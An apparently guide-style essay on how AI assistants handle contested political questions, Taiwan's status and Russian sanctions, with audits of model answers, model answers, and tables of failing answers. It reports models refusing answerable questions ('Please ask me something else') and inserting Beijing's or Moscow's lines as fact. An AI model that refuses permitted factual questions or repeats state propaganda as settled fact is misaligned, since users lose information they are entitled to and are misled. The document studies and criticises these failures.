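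UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 passed in October 1971 by 76 votes to 35. It recognised the PRC's representatives as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations" and expelled the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek, the ROC's president. The text doesn't mention Taiwan or specify who has sovereignty over it. Beijing argues that no mention was needed because Taiwan was already part of the China whose seat the PRC took over. Washington and Taipei answer that the resolution decided only who represents China. An honest summary needs to include both that the resolution doesn't mention Taiwan and that the ROC has had no UN seat since it passed.

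UN officials usually write "Taiwan, Province of China", and the international standard for country codes uses the same phrase. Ko suggests that airline and shopping websites copied it from that standard and that models learned it from those websites. Ko didn't test this, but it illustrates how Beijing's wording could reach a model without passing through state media.

Beijing's "one China principle" holds that there is one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that the PRC is its only legal government. The American "one China policy" accepts only some of this. In the 1979 communiqué that established relations with Beijing, Washington recognised the PRC as China's sole legal government and acknowledged "the Chinese position" that Taiwan is part of China, but it has never endorsed that position. Models confuse the principle with the policy. In one English answer that Ko collected, the NVIDIA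 model described in the opening section counted the United States among those that recognise Beijing's principle. Any summary of the American position also needs a date because, according to Domino Theory, a site that covers Taiwan, President Trump's language suggests an openness to reconsidering the status quo that earlier presidents avoided.

Taipei has more than one position on Taiwan's status. As Ko explains, the stated purpose of the ROC constitution's Additional Articles is to meet the nation's needs "prior to national unification", and a 1992 law still defines the mainland as ROC territory outside the Taiwan area. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which now holds the presidency, resolved in 1999 that Taiwan is a sovereign country, named the Republic of China under the current constitution, and that its territory is only the islands it governs. Ko has a stake in this argument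 too, since Taipei Times (2025) identifies him as a lawmaker for the Chinese Nationalist Party (KMT), the DPP's main rival, whose position is closer to the constitutional reading.

| Claim | Sources | Who controls them | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ROC governs Taiwan | Election results, independent reporting, the PRC's 2005 law | Both governments and independent outlets | State as fact |
| About a dozen states recognise the ROC | The two foreign ministries' lists | Rival governments | State as fact if the lists are consistent |
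| What Resolution 2758 says | The UN's text | The UN | Quote the text, attribute the interpretations |
| What each government claims | Laws, communiqués, official statements, Xinhua | The government concerned | Very strong for the position, almost none for legal title |
| What people in Taiwan want | University and foundation polls | A public university; some polls commissioned by Taipei | Strong, after checking the question |

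The FDD audit found *China Daily* in answers to a fifth of its Taiwan questions. The newspaper belongs in the fourth row, so an assistant that cites it as evidence of who governs Taiwan is using it for the wrong claim.

### Polls in Taiwan

The longest-running series comes from the Election Study Center at National Chengchi University, a public university in Taipei. Its survey question offers six answers. Two are unification as soon as possible and independence as soon as possible. The other four keep the status quo, either indefinitely or until unification, independence or a later decision. The centre's trend page, *Taiwan Independence vs. Unification with the Mainland* (2026), merges each year's surveys into one large sample. The 4,807 interviews for the first half of 2026 give a margin of error of roughly 1.4 points.

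A poll reported by Taipei Times (2024) offered similar choices, and 88.5% of respondents picked some form of the status quo. Of all respondents, 36.9% wanted to keep it indefinitely, 25.5% wanted to decide according to circumstances, 20.8% wanted to move towards independence later and 5.3% towards unification. "Nearly nine in ten support the status quo" is accurate but leaves out that about four times as many leaned towards independence as towards unification.

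Polls that offer fewer choices give different results. Taipei Times (2023) reports that in a 2023 poll by the Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation, 48.9% supported independence, 26.9% the status quo and 11.8% unification. Many people who would like independence but fear a war presumably choose "status quo, independence later" when a pollster offers it. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) argues that politicians have used the binary choice between unification and independence to advance their own agendas, with Beijing's campaign for its principle as the main example.

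Two polls from 2026 also need careful reading. According to Focus Taiwan, the English site of Taiwan's state-funded news agency, 68.9% agreed in August that Taiwan should "maintain the status quo and reject unification with the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. Taiwan's government commissioned that poll, and the question combines two issues. Someone who likes the status quo but would accept unification with a different Chinese government could not answer it clearly. In June, Focus Taiwan's *Majority reject 'one China principle,' but opposition drops* (2026) reported that 58.0% could not accept Beijing's "one China principle" as a condition for talks, compared with 72.4% to 76.9% in four earlier surveys. An assistant that relied on an older article would overstate the opposition by at least 14 points.

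### A finished answer on Taiwan

> The People's Republic of China (PRC) claims Taiwan but has never governed it. The Republic of China (ROC), whose leaders Taiwan's voters elect, has governed it separately since 1949. About a dozen states recognise the ROC, and most others recognise the PRC as China's government. Governments dispute whether Taiwan legally belongs to China. Beijing calls it an inalienable part of China. Taiwan's current government holds that neither the ROC nor the PRC is subordinate to the other, although the ROC constitution still anticipates unification. The United States acknowledges Beijing's position but has not endorsed it. UN Resolution 2758 gave China's seat to the PRC in 1971 but doesn't mention Taiwan, and governments disagree about what that means for Taiwan's status. In polls, most people in Taiwan choose some form of the status quo over immediate independence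 or unification, though they differ on what should come later.

The answer opens with the fact that most affects the user's understanding. Some users will find it evasive because it doesn't give a yes or no, but a bare "yes" would be misleading about who runs the island, and a bare "no" would be just as misleading about the legal dispute.

These three answers fail in different ways:

| Bad answer | Fault |
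|---|---|
| "Yes. Taiwan has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times." | Recites Beijing's line as fact and leaves out who governs |
| "Beijing and Taipei both claim to be in charge of Taiwan, so it is unclear who runs it." | Splits the difference on a settled fact |
| "This is a sensitive subject. Please ask me something else." | Refuses, although most of the question has a factual answer |

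The answer "No, Taiwan is a sovereign country and China has no claim to it" would have the same fault as the first answer, with the governments swapped.

### What current models say about Taiwan

Chinese models give the first kind of bad answer very often, even when the question isn't about Taiwan's status. CEIAS asked four of them its 40 questions about Taiwan and judged that 81% of the 160 answers showed significant censorship. The rate was 97.5% for Qwen 3.5, 90% for DeepSeek V3.2, 87.5% for Kimi K2.5 and 50% for GLM-5. Qwen had one of the best records on other countries, so its result here suggests a restriction specific to Taiwan.

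When asked about Taiwan's "national cuisine", Qwen began its answer with "It is important to clarify that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China." The word "national" does imply something that Beijing disputes, and a model could reasonably mention that in a clause. But Qwen opened with a legal claim and presented it as fact, although the question was about food. The 81% figure counts answers like this together with answers that withheld information, so it is a better measure of how often the models insert Beijing's position than of how much information they withhold.

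The restriction also affects answers about recognition. When CEIAS asked about other countries' policies on Taiwan, Beijing's position replaced much or all of the answer about 71% of the time in English and 95% in Mandarin. But *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of three Chinese chatbots on around 30 topics, in which questions in English, French and Japanese drew almost the same answers as questions in Mandarin. Those tests concentrated on subjects that Beijing censors, where a model may follow the official line in every language.

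Western models do better on average, but not uniformly. Ko scored 17 models on ten questions in February 2026. GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both Chinese and English, Claude Opus 4.5 passed eight in Chinese and ten in English, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Max passed none. A Taipei Times columnist (2025) also describes Grok answering a history question with a warning against splitting China, although that is one anecdote.

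Ko's benchmark has problems that an evaluator should avoid copying:

- Any answer containing "inalienable part" or "One China principle" fails, even if it attributes the phrase to Beijing. The finished answer above would fail.
- Ko reports language bias in 15 of the 17 models, but five have identical results in the two languages, which leaves 12.
- Only DeepSeek Chat's gap reached statistical significance. It passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English and none the other way round. An exact test gives a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, of a result that lopsided by chance, which is not significant by the usual standard of 0.05.

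Ko suspects that DeepSeek did worse in English because its developers aim propaganda at foreigners. A simpler explanation is that the Chinese questions were in Traditional characters, the script of Taiwan's press. In a later paper, Ko mentions a similar benchmark on which Kimi K3 passed all ten questions in Traditional characters and only one in Simplified. Tests in Chinese should therefore use both scripts. Ko also criticises the earlier scoring in that paper, because keyword rules mostly failed the models closest to Taipei's position for attributing Beijing's claim to Beijing or denying it.

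The name used in the question also affects the answer. In Simplified characters, the NVIDIA model's probability of agreeing that "Taiwan" is part of the PRC was 0.91. It fell to 0.23 when Ko wrote "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" instead.

NewsGuard tests false claims rather than opinions. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 leading AI tools on ten pro-China falsehoods, which the tools repeated 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports a 53% failure rate for seven Chinese chatbots, against 24% for ten Western ones, and attributes part of the gap to refusals to discuss Taiwan. The English failure rate in NewsGuard's 2025 audit of five Chinese models also combined repetition (40%) and non-answers (20%). An operator would need to fix repetition and non-answers separately.

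That 2025 audit also mixed two kinds of claim. It tested whether the models would repeat the claim that Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, holds a mainland identity card, which records can disprove. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) also counts the statement that Taiwan is part of China as a false claim. A model that states this as settled deserves to fail for taking a side in a legal dispute, which is a different error from getting an event wrong. If an audit reports the two together, readers can't tell which error a model made.

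Better evidence should come from an audit that Greene and Shapiro are working on with Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies Chinese influence operations. The audit will measure how often models repeated narratives linked to the Chinese Communist Party during Taiwan's 2026 elections. In their December 2026 article, Greene and Shapiro describe the work as under way and give no results. If the audit scores answers the way their Ukraine study did, it will avoid the keyword problem.

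Doublethink Lab has published a separate finding about social media. *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reports that the accounts mostly criticised the DPP and that posts from 100 of them drew more than 25 million views. An auditor could turn the narratives that were circulating into questions, but the finding doesn't show that any chatbot repeated them.

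### The same question in Chinese

An answer in Chinese should contain the same claims as the English one, with the same attributions, but it may need to explain different things. Many readers in mainland China will have learned that the ROC ended in 1949, so an answer in Simplified characters should say that a government of that name still runs Taiwan. A reader in Taipei doesn't need that sentence and may find one about what Resolution 2758 leaves out more useful.

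Translation can unintentionally change a claim. The Chinese text of the 1979 communiqué translates "acknowledges" as 承认 (*chengren*), which usually means "recognises". An assistant that copies this wording will tell its user that Washington accepted Beijing's claim. It should explain the discrepancy or use a weaker verb, such as 认识到 from the 1972 communiqué. When translating into English, the assistant has to choose between "unification" and "reunification", because 统一 covers both. Beijing's English texts usually use "reunification", which implies that Taiwan was once part of the PRC, so the assistant should use that word only in quotations.

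Words such as "our" are also ambiguous, because the assistant has to infer which country the user means. In October 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a trial chatbot that answered "Who is our country's leader?" with Xi Jinping. It also gave the national day as 1 October, which is the PRC's (Global Voices, 2024). A question in traditional characters most likely refers to Taiwan, but people in Hong Kong use those characters too. The assistant can name Taiwan's president and say it is assuming the user means Taiwan.

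A developer can check this by listing the claims in the English and Chinese answers separately and having a bilingual reader match them. An added definition is acceptable, but a missing claim, a dropped attribution such as "Beijing says", or a stronger verb is an error.

### What the sanctions on Russia were for

The question "Have sanctions on Russia failed?" has no single standard of success. Western governments have given at least four aims for the sanctions since 2022: to deter the invasion, to make Russia end it, to reduce Russia's capacity to fight, and, with the oil price cap, to cut Moscow's income while keeping Russian oil on the market.

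Official statements made before an outcome are strong evidence of a government's aim. Afterwards, the government has a reason to redescribe what it wanted. On 18 February 2022, Daleep Singh, a White House adviser, said the purpose of sanctions was to deter and prevent. Six days later, with Russian troops in Ukraine, President Biden said nobody had expected sanctions to prevent anything. An assistant that took the aim only from Biden's statement would leave out that sanctions had failed to deter the invasion.

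The threat of sanctions plainly did not deter the invasion, and sanctions have not ended the war. In December 2026, the most Greene and Shapiro could report was that peace talks might resume that month. The EU's main stated aim is to weaken Russia's ability to wage war, and judging how far sanctions have done so requires economic evidence.

### Measuring the effect

In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5% that year. According to Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency, it shrank by a little over 1%, then grew by around 4% or more in both 2023 and 2024. Growth slowed to about 1% in 2025.

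These figures show that the economy did not collapse, but they don't measure the effect of sanctions. That would require a comparison with how the economy would have done if Russia had fought the same war without sanctions. Military spending raised output, and GDP counts a tank as production even if it is destroyed a week later. Sanctions may therefore have done considerable damage while the economy was still growing.

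Oil revenue shows how hard it is to separate the effect of sanctions from other causes. Russia's finance ministry reported that its oil and gas revenue fell by about 24% in 2025, to 8.5 trillion roubles. Sanctions were one reason, but the world price of oil also fell and the rouble strengthened, so each dollar of exports brought in fewer roubles. The gap between the price of Russian crude and the world price is a better measure of their effect. If Russia exports 5 million barrels a day at a discount of $12 (illustrative figures), it loses 5 million × $12 × 365, or about $22 billion a year. Even this may be too high, because part of the discount pays for shipping and some of the shippers are Russian.

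Sanctions have made imports more expensive for Russia, a cost that GDP doesn't capture. Heli Simola, an economist at the Bank of Finland's research institute, found that Chinese exporters' prices for goods under Western export controls rose by about 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for buyers elsewhere. Russia still got many of the electronics it wanted, but the same money bought fewer of them.

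### Using Russian statistics when some are missing

Russia's customs service stopped publishing detailed trade figures in April 2022 and later resumed only broad totals. The finance ministry cut back its breakdown of spending the same year, and in 2023 the government stopped releasing figures for oil production.

A missing data series is weak evidence that the numbers are bad. Officials would hide an embarrassing fall, but they would also hide healthy trade to protect the companies and routes involved from new sanctions. The assistant should tell the user that the data are missing and look for another way to measure the same thing.

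For trade, an assistant can use the records of Russia's trading partners, which economists call mirror statistics. China's customs agency recorded about $245 billion of trade with Russia in 2024, up from $147 billion in 2021. China's government controls that agency and has a reason to obscure shipments that could expose Chinese companies to sanctions, so the total is more reliable than the entries for sensitive goods. Mirror statistics also miss goods that reach Russia through a third country such as Kyrgyzstan. For oil, several research groups estimate exports by tracking tankers, and an assistant can compare estimates from two groups that use different data.

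GDP is harder to check, because it depends on how fast prices rose:

real growth = (1 + growth in roubles) / (1 + inflation) − 1

If output measured in roubles rises by 12% and prices rise by 8%, real growth is 3.7%. If prices really rose by 11%, real growth is only 0.9%. A small understatement of inflation can therefore account for most of a year's reported growth. In a 2024 report, the Stockholm Institute of Transition Economics argued that Russia's official inflation figure was probably too low and its growth figure too high. Sweden's government commissioned the report and supports the sanctions, but readers can check the arithmetic and substitute their own price estimates. Russia's central bank also kept its interest rate at 21% from October 2024 until June 2025, which suggests that officials thought inflation was a serious problem.

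Every major source on this question has an interest in the answer:

| Source | Its government's interest | Use it for | Don't rely on it alone for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASS, Rosstat, Russia's finance ministry | Wants sanctions to look futile | Moscow's position; figures that embarrass Moscow, such as falling revenue | Growth and inflation |
| Xinhua, China's customs agency | Opposes the sanctions and buys discounted oil | Beijing's position; total trade | Trade in restricted goods |
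| Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty | Its American funder imposes sanctions | Reporting on conditions inside Russia | Whether American policy is working |
| European Commission, Eurostat | Has to justify the cost to member states | The text of the sanctions; EU trade | The claim that sanctions are working |

EU figures can mislead as much as Russian ones. The Commission reports that Russia's share of the EU's gas imports fell from 45% in 2021 to 19% in 2024. Both figures may be right, but the EU hadn't banned Russian pipeline gas in those years, and the fall began when Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, cut deliveries in 2022.

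### Whether sanctions need UN approval

Whether sanctions work is a separate question from whether they are legal. Article 41 of the UN Charter allows the Security Council to order all members to impose sanctions, but it has not done so against Russia, which has a veto. Russia and China conclude from this that the existing sanctions are illegal.

Much of what the EU and United States have done probably doesn't need the Council's permission. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that a state has no general duty to keep trading with another unless a treaty requires it. World Trade Organization rules do limit trade restrictions, but with an exception for essential security interests. In a case decided in 2019, Russia successfully used that exception to defend its restrictions on goods in transit against a challenge by Ukraine.

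Freezing about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves is harder to defend, because international law normally protects such assets. Supporters call the freeze a countermeasure, meaning an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's serious breach. Ukraine, as the victim, could clearly take countermeasures. Whether Germany or Japan can do so on Ukraine's behalf is unsettled, and the UN's International Law Commission deliberately left the point open in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Both sides cite nonbinding General Assembly resolutions. Supporters point to the March 2022 vote in which 141 states deplored Russia's aggression, and opponents point to repeated resolutions against "unilateral coercive measures", which pass mainly with the votes of developing countries.

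China also weakened its stated rule in 2021 by sanctioning members of the European Parliament without a UN decision. An assistant that describes American sanctions as a possible breach should apply the same standard to China's.

### A finished answer on sanctions

> Whether sanctions on Russia have worked depends on the aim. The threat of sanctions did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, and sanctions have not made it withdraw, but they have made the war more expensive. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, and Russia has often had to sell oil at a discount and pay more for restricted electronics. Russia's economy did not collapse. By official figures, it shrank slightly in 2022, grew strongly in 2023 and 2024, and slowed to about 1% growth in 2025. War spending drove much of the growth, and Russia withholds some of the data needed to check the figures.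 Nobody can measure exactly how much sanctions have cost Russia, because oil prices and the war also affected its economy. Russia and China say that sanctions legally need UN Security Council approval. The EU and United States disagree, and lawyers are most divided over the frozen reserves.

The opening "it depends" would be a poor start if the answer stopped there, but the next sentence gives two clear failures. Bad answers to this question tend to look like these:

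| Bad answer | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Yes. Sanctions have backfired on the West and made Russia stronger." | Recites Moscow's line |
| "The West says it froze Russia's reserves and Moscow says it stole them, so it is unclear whether Russia can use the money." | Splits the difference on a settled fact, since both sides agree that Russia can't |
| "I can't take a position on political matters." | Refuses, although growth, revenue and prices are measurable |

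Quoting only the Commission to show that sanctions are "working" would be no better than the first.

### The same question in Russian

A Russian reader may want amounts in roubles, the Russian names of the agencies, and an explanation of how the oil price cap works. The answer can also cite different sources, because a link is more useful if the reader can understand the page. But assistants cite Russian state media much more often in Russian, so searching only in that language is risky. The assistant should search in both languages and then look for Russian-language pages that support the same claims, including pages from independent outlets that now work from abroad.

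The verdict on each aim, the growth figures, the warning about missing data and the word "invading" should stay as they are. The answer can quote Russian officials' terms, such as "illegal restrictive measures" for sanctions, if it attributes them to the Russian government.

Word choice carries a legal risk in Russian that it doesn't in English, because Russia has prosecuted people under a 2022 law for "discrediting" its armed forces. If a user says they live in Russia and plan to publish the text, the assistant should explain that risk and let them decide what to change.
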